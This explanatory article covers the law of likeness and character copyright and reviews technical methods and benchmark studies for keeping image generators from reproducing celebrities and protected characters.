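# Preventing generative models from reproducing real people's likeness and protected characters

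## What is protected, and where a generator can be stopped

Image and video generators turn a written description, an uploaded picture or both into a new picture or clip. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, much of it taken from the public internet. These collections include photographs of real people and drawings of characters that companies own, and the trained models can produce new, recognisable pictures of these people and characters. Developers, online platforms, courts and legislatures have all tried to limit this, using very different methods. Some methods filter what users type, some alter the model, and some look for copies after publication.

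A request for a video of the actor Tom Hanks walking through a park with Elsa, the queen in Disney's cartoon *Frozen*, raises two separate legal questions. One concerns Hanks's likeness, the features by which people recognise him, chiefly his face and voice. The other concerns Elsa as a protected character, a fictional character whose distinctive appearance is covered by copyright and sometimes also by trademark law. An agreement with either Hanks or Disney does not give a service permission to use what the other controls.

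### The actor

American law protects likeness mainly through the right of publicity, which many other countries call a personality right. *From Merchandise to Movies* (Sheffner, 2026) describes it as state law against exploiting a person's name, image, likeness or voice without permission, typically for commercial purposes such as advertising or merchandise. The right covers a person's identity in any picture. Copyright covers a particular work, such as a photograph or film, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it does not protect a person's identity in itself, even inside a copyrighted work. A generated clip can therefore violate a person's right of publicity without copying any existing footage. Living people do not normally have to register anything, but heirs sometimes must after the person's death, as in California.

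The scope of the right varies by state. Indiana's statute covers gestures and mannerisms. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and a long gown turning letters on a board. A New York court had already ruled against Christian Dior for using a lookalike of Jacqueline Onassis in an advertisement. The Dior ruling is awkward for anyone building a detector, because the picture showed another real woman's face and was unlawful because it evoked Onassis to sell Dior's products.

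State laws protecting likeness make exceptions for speech. California exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, and Ohio exempts many kinds of expressive works, including fiction and audiovisual works. New York's rule on digital replicas (realistic computer-made images, videos or voices of identifiable people) of dead performers exempts parody, satire and criticism. The same fake Hanks could therefore be unlawful in an advertisement for a dental plan, a use Hanks has complained of, and lawful in a satirical sketch. Newer statutes on digital replicas change some of these limits. Protection after death varies even more. The U.S. Copyright Office counted 27 states that grant it, for periods ranging from 20 years in Virginia to 100 in Indiana. Tennessee sets no limit as long as someone keeps exploiting the identity.

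### The character

Copyright in Elsa does not give Disney a monopoly on queens with magic powers. Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, set out the Ninth Circuit's test in a dispute over replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. A character qualifies if it

1. has physical as well as conceptual qualities,
2. shows consistent, identifiable traits, so that people recognise it as the same character wherever it appears, and
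3. is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile qualified for copyright protection as a character. A masked magician in standard magician's clothes had failed to qualify in an earlier case, and a bearded wizard with a pointed hat and a staff would presumably fail for the same reason. *Copyrights and Fictional Tropes*, published by the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, acknowledges that anyone can use costumes and character types that are standard for a setting.

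A character need not look the same each time to be protected. The Batmobile had been a sleek car in one story and an armoured tank in another, and Ikuta compared the difference to James Bond changing from swimming trunks into a tuxedo. Owners also control derivative works, meaning new works based on the old one, so putting Elsa in a park where no film has ever shown her is not in itself a defence. Irreverence does not guarantee a defence either. American courts apply the fair use exception case by case, and in 1978 Disney won against comic books that placed its characters in a promiscuous, drug-taking counterculture.

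Copyright in a character expires. In the United States it generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death or, for works that companies commission, 95 years after publication, and works published before 1931 are out of copyright. A character who appears in many works can be partly out of copyright. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that anyone may use Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson as the stories from before 1923 portray them, while material added in later stories stayed under copyright. A filter that blocks such a character's name blocks requests for the public-domain version as well as the protected one.

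Hanks and Elsa are separate figures, but a live-action character shares the actor's face, and American courts have not clearly settled what happens when both rights apply to it. In the 1990s the company Host International took a licence from Paramount, which owned the sitcom *Cheers*, and put talking robots based on the bar regulars Norm and Cliff into airport bars. The two actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued over their likenesses. A trial judge threw the case out because the robots' faces looked nothing like them, but an appeals panel revived it. Judge Kozinski (1999), in *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.*, dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. He argued that nobody can recreate such a character without reminding viewers of the actor, so the ruling in effect let actors veto a studio's use of its own character. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand, and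 the Los Angeles Times, in *Paramount’s Claim for Character Ownership in ‘Cheers’ Case Rejected*, reported that the actors could now go before a jury. O’Connor, in *“It’s a Little Known Fact” That Copyright Law Is in Conflict*, notes that courts still cite the case although it never clearly resolved the conflict. A video service that licenses a film character from a studio may therefore not get the right to use the face everyone associates with it.

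### How a diffusion model draws them

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. Their training comes down to one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times. A program takes a captioned picture $x$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and gives the neural network the spoiled result

$$z = \alpha x + \sigma \epsilon,$$

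where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set how much picture and how much noise remain. The network estimates the noise, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. The network also receives the caption, so it comes to use the words as evidence about what lies under the noise.

To generate a picture, the program runs this in reverse:

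1. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, such that similar texts lie close together.
2. The program fills a canvas with pure noise.
3. The network takes the canvas and the embedding and estimates which part of the canvas is noise.
4. The program removes some of that noise and returns to step 3 with a slightly cleaner canvas, often a few dozen times.

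Many models do all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing power, and video models treat a sequence of frames the same way.

Because the prompt enters as an embedding, it can produce a character without naming it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They looked for such trigger words in two ways, by measuring how close a word's embedding is to that of the character's name and by counting how often the word and name occur together in training text. Counting in a large set of image captions worked best. This is consistent with the model associating "videogame, plumber" with Mario because so many of the captioned videogame plumbers on the web are him.

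Left to itself, the procedure follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the caption for a random share of the pictures, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt (the conditional estimate) and without one (the unconditional estimate). At each step of generation the program computes both and combines them:

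$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

The bracket is the change the prompt makes to the estimate, and the weight $w$ scales it. As *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, $w = 0$ ignores the prompt, $w = 1$ gives the plain conditional estimate, and anything above 1 exaggerates the prompt's influence. (In Ho and Salimans's notation, the weight is one lower than the $w$ here.) Suppose that for one point on the canvas the unconditional estimate is 0.2 and the conditional estimate is 0.3. With $w = 7$, the program uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is far above both estimates.

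Stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety, which is the trade-off Ho and Salimans set out to achieve. It may also help explain why Mario appears, since a model under strong guidance is less likely to draw a less typical plumber, though this is a guess that they did not test. Developers can also use the same formula to steer a model away from unwanted content with a negative prompt, a text that lists what should not appear. The usual implementation replaces the unconditional estimate with the estimate for that text, so each step moves away from, say, a red cap and a moustache.

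### Learning a character and memorising a picture

Training pictures of Elsa show her standing, running and singing, from the left and from behind, but her braid, dress and facial proportions stay the same. A network that has to estimate the noise in these pictures does best by learning the constant features separately from the pose, because it can then reuse what it has learned about poses from millions of pictures of other people. When a user asks for Elsa on a bicycle, the model combines her features with that pose, even if no training picture shows that scene.

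Memorisation in the narrow sense, by contrast, means that the model stores a particular training image. If the same film poster appears hundreds of times in the training data with the same caption, the easiest way to estimate the noise added to it is to store the poster, and the model may then reproduce it almost exactly. Developers can reduce this by deleting duplicates before training. In their survey of protection methods, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider such filtering attractive because it works with any model, but note that it depends on accurate similarity search and misses images that the model memorises after a single occurrence in the data.

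Removing duplicates from the training data does even less about Elsa, because her pictures are not duplicates of one another. A search of the data for a near-copy of the bicycle picture would find nothing. He et al. argue that characters behave like concepts, which appear in many poses and sizes, so methods designed for near-verbatim copying are hard to apply to them. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, however, a new pose doesn't matter if people still recognise the character. A developer can therefore show, truthfully, that its model never reproduces a training image, even if the model still generates protected characters and real people's faces.

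### Where a control can act

Someone can intervene at seven points between when training pictures are collected and when a clip circulates online. At each point, the people in charge need to know something in advance.

| Point of control | What happens there | What someone must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out or degrades pictures before training | Which pictures show which people and characters, captioned or not |
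| Weights | The developer changes the trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen person or character (concept erasure) | Whom to erase |
| Prompt | A prompt filter blocks or rewrites the user's text | The names, nicknames and descriptions that users will try |
| Uploaded image | A similar filter checks the picture that the user supplies | Whose face it shows, and whether that person agreed |
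| Sampling | The service steers the denoising steps away from certain content | Which features to avoid, before there is a picture to look at |
| Output | An output classifier examines the finished image or video, and the service releases or withholds it | What every protected face and character looks like |
| After publication | A platform takes down a copy that is already online | Where the copies are, and who has the right to object |

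Prompt filters take few resources and leave the model unchanged. Shi and colleagues see this as their weakness, because ambiguous or cleverly reworded prompts get past the filter and the model can still draw the character. Changing the weights targets that ability directly, but may make the model worse at drawing other things. It also doesn't help with uploads. If a user supplies a photograph of Hanks, the model can copy his face from the photograph, largely regardless of whether it ever learned his likeness.

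Who runs the model matters as much as the choice of control. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so users can switch off every check from the prompt to the output. Only the developer's work on the data and the weights remains, and users can retrain the weights too. A commercial service can run all of the controls at once, out of users' sight. Google states that it checks for celebrities in both the prompt and the finished image, while OpenAI's documentation for its 2023 model DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures, only one of which mentions intellectual property. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports both facts. Because outsiders know so little about how a service works inside, the paper treats the whole service as a single "model" and records whether it returns a refusal, a picture in which the paper's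 detector recognises nothing protected, or a picture in which it recognises something protected.

Nearly all the research on the middle rows of the table assumes a diffusion model. Some recent systems build pictures piece by piece, as a language model writes text, and Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether those systems need different safeguards. Checks on prompts, uploads and outputs should still work because they sit outside the model, but erasure and guidance methods may not.

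### Two kinds of error

Each of these controls sometimes blocks a picture or request it should allow (a false positive) and sometimes allows one it should block (a false negative).

Suppose a service produces 10,000 clips, of which 100 show a real person without permission. Its output classifier catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5 (false negatives). It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 clips, which makes 99 false positives. Slightly more than half of the 194 blocked clips are mistakes, because innocent clips are so much more common. At ten million clips a day, the same rates produce 99,000 wrongful blocks and 5,000 misses.

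Some of the 99 will be lookalikes. Others may really show Hanks, in a film trailer he agreed to or a news parody that the law allows. A better face matcher would not keep the service from wrongly blocking the images that do show him, because that requires information about consent and purpose that the picture doesn't contain.

Researchers often report a single accuracy figure, the share of all decisions that were correct. He and colleagues, for example, report 82.5 per cent for the model they used to detect characters. This figure combines the two types of error and can be very misleading when violations are rare. The classifier in the example above judges 9,896 of 10,000 clips correctly, or 98.96 per cent. Releasing every clip would be the correct decision for 9,900 of them, or 99 per cent.

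## A test of fourteen image models with named and described characters and celebrities

In March 2026 Hoag and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, a research arm of the Japanese electronics and entertainment group, sent the same 1,809 prompts to fourteen image models. Eleven were commercial services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI, and three were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. The prompts concerned 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 38 superheroes and villains, 43 other comic, cartoon and manga characters, 35 video game characters and 39 company logos. Each subject got nine prompts:

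- one that simply names it, such as "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)",
- two that name it and add a description of its appearance,
- two descriptions of about 30 words without the name,
- two descriptions of about 60 words without the name,
- two lists of up to 50 keywords without the name.

Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote the descriptions, and a filter rejected any that contained the name or an alias. The descriptions vary in quality, and one gives Wonder Woman golden hair. They represent prompts that a service could receive either from someone trying to get around a name filter or from someone who just wants a picture of a plumber and has never thought about Mario.

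The study's two measures are simple shares of the $N$ prompts. Let $B_i$ be 1 if the service refuses prompt $i$ because of its content rules, and 0 otherwise. Let $D_i$ be 1 if an automatic detector recognises a protected character, celebrity or logo in the resulting picture, and 0 if it doesn't or if there is no picture. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i, \qquad \text{occurrence rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i.$$

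The formula is for one picture per prompt, but the researchers requested two to reduce the effect of chance. Both rates have all prompts as the denominator, so a service can lower its occurrence rate by refusing more prompts. The last column below therefore shows the occurrence rate divided by the share of prompts that the service accepted.

| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Recognised share of accepted prompts |
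|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Stability AI Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| Stability AI Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 42% |
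| Stability AI Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open-weight) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open-weight) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open-weight) | 0% | 34% | 34% |

Most models have an occurrence rate between 30 and 45 per cent. The three that refuse most have low rates, as expected. DALL·E 3 also has a low rate, 18 per cent, but it refuses only about one prompt in nine, so something other than refusal must explain it. DALL·E 3 may be worse at drawing characters, or the rate may be low because OpenAI rewrites users' prompts before generation.

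The services give no reasons for their refusals. The researchers counted a refusal when a service returned its error code for content moderation, though something other than a protected subject could have triggered it. Nano Banana has no such code, so they counted an "unknown" error as a refusal when it appeared on prompts that other services had refused.

### Names, descriptions and faces

Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that named their subject. Nearly all the prompts they accepted were for logos, which make up 19 per cent of the subjects, so they refused almost every prompt that named a person or character. Adding a description after the name made little difference.

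The models refused far fewer prompts when the name was left out. On average, they refused 7 to 8 per cent of prompts that had only a description or keywords. That average includes the three open-weight models, which never refuse; for the eleven commercial services alone, it is about 9 or 10 per cent. The occurrence rate also fell, from about 50 per cent with the name to 27 or 28 per cent without it, because a description doesn't always produce the character. Still, by the detector's count, more than a quarter of attempts without the name gave a recognisable result.

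Titan did better than most models on descriptions. It refused 29 per cent of the 30-word descriptions and 42 per cent of the 60-word ones, which suggests that it checks more than a list of names. It refused 66 per cent of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes, but another 17 per cent led to a character the detector recognised. That is about half of the prompts Titan accepted, compared with 59 per cent for FLUX.1-dev, which has no filter.

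Averaged over all models, 48 per cent of the 60-word superhero descriptions produced a recognised subject, compared with 8 per cent of the 60-word celebrity descriptions. A likely reason is that words can specify a costume much better than a face. Wonder Woman can be identified by her tiara, golden lasso and red and blue bodysuit with a star, but many men besides the actor Daniel Craig have short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that their celebrity descriptions were rather generic, but point out that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data, erased their faces from the model, or altered faces in finished pictures. If the descriptions caused the low rate, it is weak evidence of how well services protect faces, since a user can supply a photograph instead.

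Nano Banana refused 39 per cent of the short celebrity descriptions and 34 per cent of the long ones, but only 4 or 5 per cent of the equivalent descriptions of video game characters. None of these prompts named anybody. No other model produced a recognisable celebrity from more than about a fifth of the celebrity descriptions, so many of Nano Banana's refusals probably blocked images that would not have resembled any particular person.

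Logos were the least protected category. The three strictest services refused 1 to 2 per cent of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30 to 70 per cent in the other categories. DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing logo prompts more often (24 per cent) than those in any other category. Google's Imagen models refused more than 5 per cent of prompts only for superheroes and villains. Each company seems to have decided separately which rights holders to worry about.

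Fame affected refusals less than the researchers had expected. They assumed that companies put the best-known names on their block lists first, but the refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high for famous subjects as for less famous ones, and the occurrence rate was 1.7 times as high. Both comparisons are weak evidence about very obscure characters, because the "less mainstream" subjects came from Llama 3.1-8B and are all ones a small language model could name. The detector may also fail to recognise a minor character that a model has drawn well.

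### How often the detector is wrong

The detector is a vision-language model, a language model that takes pictures as well as text. Hoag and colleagues compared fourteen such models on 14,809 pictures, some from the web and some from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and chose Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. It reached an accuracy of 67.7 per cent and an F1 score of 71.3 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pictures that contain the subject, with recall, the share of pictures containing the subject that the detector flags.

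Neither score gives the false positive rate directly, but together they determine it if the F1 score is for the positive class. People had labelled 6,885 of the pictures positive and 7,924 negative. Call the number of correctly flagged pictures $t$ and the number of wrongly flagged ones $f$. Then

$$\frac{2t}{t + f + 6885} = 0.713, \qquad \frac{t + 7924 - f}{14809} = 0.677,$$

which gives $t \approx 5940$ and $f \approx 3840$. Recall is therefore about 86 per cent, precision about 61 per cent, and the false positive rate about 48 per cent. This fits the researchers' own remark that the Qwen3-VL models had high recall, moderate precision and a tendency to see protected subjects too often. For comparison, a detector that answered "yes" to every picture would score 63.5 per cent on F1. The chosen detector beats that, though not by a lot.

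The test set's labels exaggerate the detector's false positive rate of 48 per cent. A picture counted as positive only if it contained the subject it was supposed to show. Annotators also noted whether it contained several protected subjects, but that did not change the label. The detector, however, had to look for any celebrity, character or logo. If a web search for a minor Korean actor returned a photograph of Taylor Swift, the picture would be labelled negative, and correctly recognising Swift would count as a false positive. It isn't clear how often this happened.

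The results also show that the detector cannot be wrongly flagging 48 per cent of all harmless pictures. FLUX.1-dev refuses nothing, so at that error rate its occurrence rate would be about 48 per cent even if it never drew a protected subject. Its actual rate is 34 per cent. The detector also flagged only 1 to 4 per cent of FLUX's pictures from celebrity descriptions, so its error rate on ordinary-looking people must be at least that low.

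The detector probably makes most of its mistakes on near misses. The synthetic negatives in the test set are pictures in which Stable Diffusion tried to draw a named subject and annotators decided that it had failed. A superhero description can easily produce the same kind of picture, a muscular woman in a tiara who isn't quite Wonder Woman. With recall $r$ and false positive rate $q$, an observed share $o$ corresponds to a true share of

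$$p = \frac{o - q}{r - q}.$$

For FLUX's 59 per cent on 60-word superhero descriptions, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 per cent (if $q = 0.48$) to about 67 per cent (if $q = 0.04$). The results still support the claim that descriptions often produce protected characters, but the exact rates for descriptions are not very reliable. The refusal rates don't depend on the detector. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, although the detector may penalise a service that deliberately draws lookalikes instead of refusing.

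Sony isn't neutral either. It owns film and game studios, and the benchmark includes Aloy, the heroine of its *Horizon* games. A detector that overcounts makes rivals' generators look worse, which suits a company that owns characters. But Hoag and colleagues published the detector's scores and chose an open-weight model so that others can repeat the test. They also state that a recognisable picture doesn't necessarily infringe. The first Mickey Mouse, who wore no white gloves, is out of copyright in the United States, but a detector that outputs only "Mickey Mouse" doesn't distinguish him from the later, protected version.

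Earlier detectors were worse. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Mario. The researchers collected 200 pictures for each character, including many that resembled the character but that people judged not to be him. Recall was mostly close to 100 per cent, while precision was often between 40 and 70 per cent. Without examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 found every Spider-Man, but with a precision of 42 per cent. The paper reports that 41 per cent of the pictures in the Spider-Man set were positives. For all five characters, Claude's precision was within two percentage points of the proportion of positives, about what it would get by flagging every picture. When Claude was first shown some labelled examples, its precision on Spider-Man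 rose to 56 per cent.

The wording of the question also affects accuracy. He and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4V was 82.5 per cent accurate when they asked it whether a picture showed any copyrighted character, but 69 per cent accurate when they named the character in the question. Perhaps naming a character biases the detector towards reporting that it is present.

### Rewriting the prompt

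A service can also accept a request and try to draw something else. He et al. studied this on 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, using instructions that people had extracted from DALL·E's prompt rewriter. Under these instructions, a language model replaces a copyrighted character with a different, specific one. For a real person, it keeps the gender and physique and changes a few other details.

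The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the characters' names in this way and gave the results to Playground v2.5, an open image model. GPT-4V recognised about 30 of the 50 characters in images made from the plain names, and 14 in images made from the rewritten prompts. One rewritten prompt for Mario shows why the method fails so often. It avoids the name but asks for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a red cap, a bushy moustache and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the five words most associated with the character in web captions, compared with 0.39 for those that avoided it.

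Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, try to find such words automatically. Their system splits a prompt into parts such as subject, clothing and colours, measures how close each part's embedding is to a list of risky phrases, and replaces the riskiest parts. In their example, a plumber in a red cap becomes a technician in a neutral-coloured protective cap. This change is appropriate if the user wanted Mario, but it frustrates a user who only wanted a plumber. The system also fine-tunes the image model and compares pictures with a protected reference image. Its detection accuracy was 73.5 per cent on one dataset and 59.3 per cent on another. The paper gives only sample pictures, not rates, to show how well the system prevents copies.

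### Negative prompts

A negative prompt, as the previous section explained, takes the place of the unconditional estimate in the guidance formula. Written out, the noise estimate becomes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}}) = w\,\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - (w - 1)\,\epsilon_{\text{neg}}.$$

With the common setting $w = 7.5$, the program takes 7.5 times the estimate for the prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate for the unwanted text.

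If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two estimates are equal and everything cancels except one copy of $\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$. The model still follows the request for Mario, but without exaggerating it. When He et al. used each character's name as both prompts, the number of recognised characters fell only from 30 to 24. Rewriting the prompt first, while keeping the name as the negative prompt, reduced the number to 8, and adding ten telltale keywords to the negative prompt reduced it to 4.

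The same cancellation causes trouble when the prompt and the negative prompt merely overlap. Imagine that "plumber" moves the noise estimate in the direction (1, 0) and "Mario" moves it in the direction (0.8, 0.6), since Mario is mostly a plumber. Subtracting one from the other leaves (0.2, −0.6), which has hardly any plumber left in it. A method known as Perp-Neg first removes the shared part from the negative direction. If $p$ is the prompt's direction and $n$ the unwanted one, both measured from the unconditional estimate, it subtracts only

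$$n_{\perp} = n - \frac{\langle p, n\rangle}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p.$$

Here $n_{\perp}$ is (0, 0.6), and the result (1, −0.6) keeps the plumber and moves away from what is special about Mario.

Xu and colleagues used negative prompts, including this method, to make the lookalikes that fooled their seven detectors. A service that adopts negative prompts will therefore produce many of the kind of pictures that vision-language models judge least accurately, so an automatic evaluation may well underrate the defence.

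Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), of the reinsurance company Munich Re, avoided this problem by using human judges in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. The researchers tested the same 50 characters on three other open models. They also added instructions to the prompts, asking for an original design legally distinct from copyrighted material. The table shows the share of characters that the judges found in the pictures. The first row is the Playground experiment with GPT-4V as judge, converted to percentages.

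| Model | No defence | Rewriting | Name as negative prompt | Both | Both, with extra keywords or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 61% | 29% | 47% | 15% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 2–4% |
| PixArt | 66% | 32% | 44% | 10% | 4–6% |

With 50 characters, 2 per cent is a single character, so the small differences in the last column mean nothing. It is still clear that neither method is enough alone and that the two together remove most copies. The written instructions alone are much less reliable. They cut the rate from 68 to 6 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2, but only from 78 to 72 per cent on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Video may be harder too. The combined defence of He and colleagues still left 11 of 50 characters recognisable in clips from VideoFusion, an early video model.

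With these defences, users sometimes don't get what they asked for. Sarna and colleagues report that negative prompts lowered their relevance score by about 15 per cent in one comparison, and that some pictures contained nothing but background. Such pictures count as complete successes in the table. The relevance score is also flawed, because it measures how well a picture matches keywords for the character, such as Mario's red hat and moustache, and so falls when the defence works. The evaluation by He and colleagues covered only general traits, such as whether a request for Mickey Mouse produced a cartoon mouse, and found no loss from combining the two methods.

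This assumes that the service knows which name to put in the negative prompt. If the user types only a description, the service must first work out whom it describes. He et al. asked a language model whether prompts resembled copyrighted characters. It caught 94 per cent of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a hundred described a protected character, more than three quarters of the model's flags would be wrong. A wrong flag does less harm here than in a filter that refuses prompts, because the user still gets a picture, though one steered away from a character they hadn't requested.

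### Correcting the picture during generation

A picture contains evidence that the prompt doesn't, and a service need not wait for the finished picture to use it. Once the network has estimated the noise, the program can rearrange the noising formula $z = \alpha x + \sigma\epsilon$ to guess the clean picture at any step:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z - \sigma\hat{\epsilon}}{\alpha}.$$

Early guesses are blurry but already show the general layout.

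Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, use these guesses to catch a character while it is forming. Their method works as follows:

1. At each early step, the image-and-text model CLIP turns the guessed picture into an embedding.
2. The program compares it with the embedding of each banned name. It does nothing as long as every similarity stays below a threshold of 0.19.
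3. If a similarity exceeds the threshold, the program adjusts the embedding of the user's prompt in small steps to bring the similarity down.
4. It then starts the picture again from the same initial noise with the adjusted embedding, and repeats the check up to three or five times.

The test covered ten characters on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts that named them and prompts that only described them. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini recognised the character in 83.5 per cent of pictures. The correction reduced this to 4 per cent, or to 0 with more computation. Characters not on the banned list remained recognisable in about 80 per cent of pictures, down from 84.

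Other methods blocked less or did more damage to pictures of other characters. Prompt rewriting let 8.5 per cent through and reduced the recognisability of other characters to 64 per cent, even though the rewriter was instructed to leave harmless prompts alone. SAFREE, which shifts the prompt's embedding away from banned words without using the picture, let 41 per cent through. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers every picture away from the banned text, let nothing through but left only 63 per cent of the other characters' pictures recognisable.

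The method is attractive for a mass service because the extra checks hardly slow ordinary users down. In speed tests with nudity as the banned content, harmless prompts took about 1.9 seconds whatever the settings, while prompts that triggered corrections took up to 7. The length of the banned list is more worrying. In the character test, Sakurai and colleagues banned only one character at a time. On an older model they then banned nudity, Mickey Mouse and Elsa together without losing image quality. Adding Picasso's style as a fourth item raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 12.8 to 27.2. They suspect each new item shrinks the region where a picture is acceptable, and Disney alone would want far more than four items banned. The method also inherits CLIP's confusions, so it misses some indirect prompts and sometimes ruins harmless pictures that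 share features with a banned one.

*InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, combines several of these ideas. A classifier uses prompts' embeddings to sort them into unsafe, risky and benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adjusts the embeddings of risky ones. Partway through generation, a detector then checks the model's estimate of the finished picture. Stopping a picture at this stage saves at least half of the denoising steps. The system's safety rate was 97.9 to 98.8 per cent on five open-weight models, but that figure covers pornography and gore as well as characters. It also disturbed harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5 per cent less than ordinary filters on the prompt and the finished picture.

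*InGuard* is unusual in deliberately testing lookalikes. Its benchmark forbids five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. The requests that the system should allow include a round blue robot animal that resembles the robot cat Doraemon, and SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star. Patrick is also someone's intellectual property, so "harmless" here only means absent from the list. Snow White was a fairy-tale character in the public domain long before Disney drew her, so blocking her name creates the same problem as blocking Sherlock Holmes's.

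None of the experiments with rewriting, negative prompts or correction measured how well these methods protect the faces of real people.

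## CommonCanvas: a model trained only on licensed photographs still draws Spider-Man

Rewritten prompts, negative prompts and corrections during generation are all meant to stop a model that can already draw Mario from doing so. A developer can also try to keep Mario out of the training data, so that the model never learns what he looks like. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because their users can switch off safeguards added after training. But it is hard to do, as shown by CommonCanvas, a family of image models trained only on openly licensed pictures.

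### Filtering a training set

The simplest filter searches captions for a name and drops the matching pictures. It misses a boy in a Spider-Man costume if the caption says "Tom's birthday", and it misses pictures of a person captioned with another of their names. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, counted 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that name in LAION-2B, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Another 12,177 were captioned "Thandie Newton". Caption matching also removes pictures unnecessarily, since on average only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or art style showed that person or style.

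In image matching, a program turns each training picture into an embedding, compares it with embeddings of reference pictures or of words such as "painting", and drops the training picture if the similarity is above a threshold. To match people, the program needs an embedding model that can tell faces apart. Verma and colleagues abandoned one such model, Facenet, because it struggled to distinguish between people in certain demographic groups.

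Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, used both methods to remove paintings, drawings and other art from a large collection of photographs. They checked 10,000 pictures by hand before filtering and 10,000 afterwards, and the number containing art fell from 315 to 72. Sculptures fell from 120 to 29 and logos from 36 to 12, while installation art stayed at 12. The filter discarded about a fifth of the collection. By these figures, it caught roughly 80 per cent of the art, and only about one in eight discarded pictures contained any. The 9.11 million pictures that remained would still include some 65,000 with art.

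More elaborate detectors do better. Child-safety organisations want developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 ways of finding these pictures. The best method found 94 per cent of them and needed a lot of computing power. In a collection of billions of images, it would still miss millions of pictures of children.

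Even with a perfect detector, someone has to decide what to remove. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photographs, or photographs where the person is only in the background. Removing all copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man would not necessarily remove photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes, or of Spider-Man murals and toys. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot that nobody objects to.

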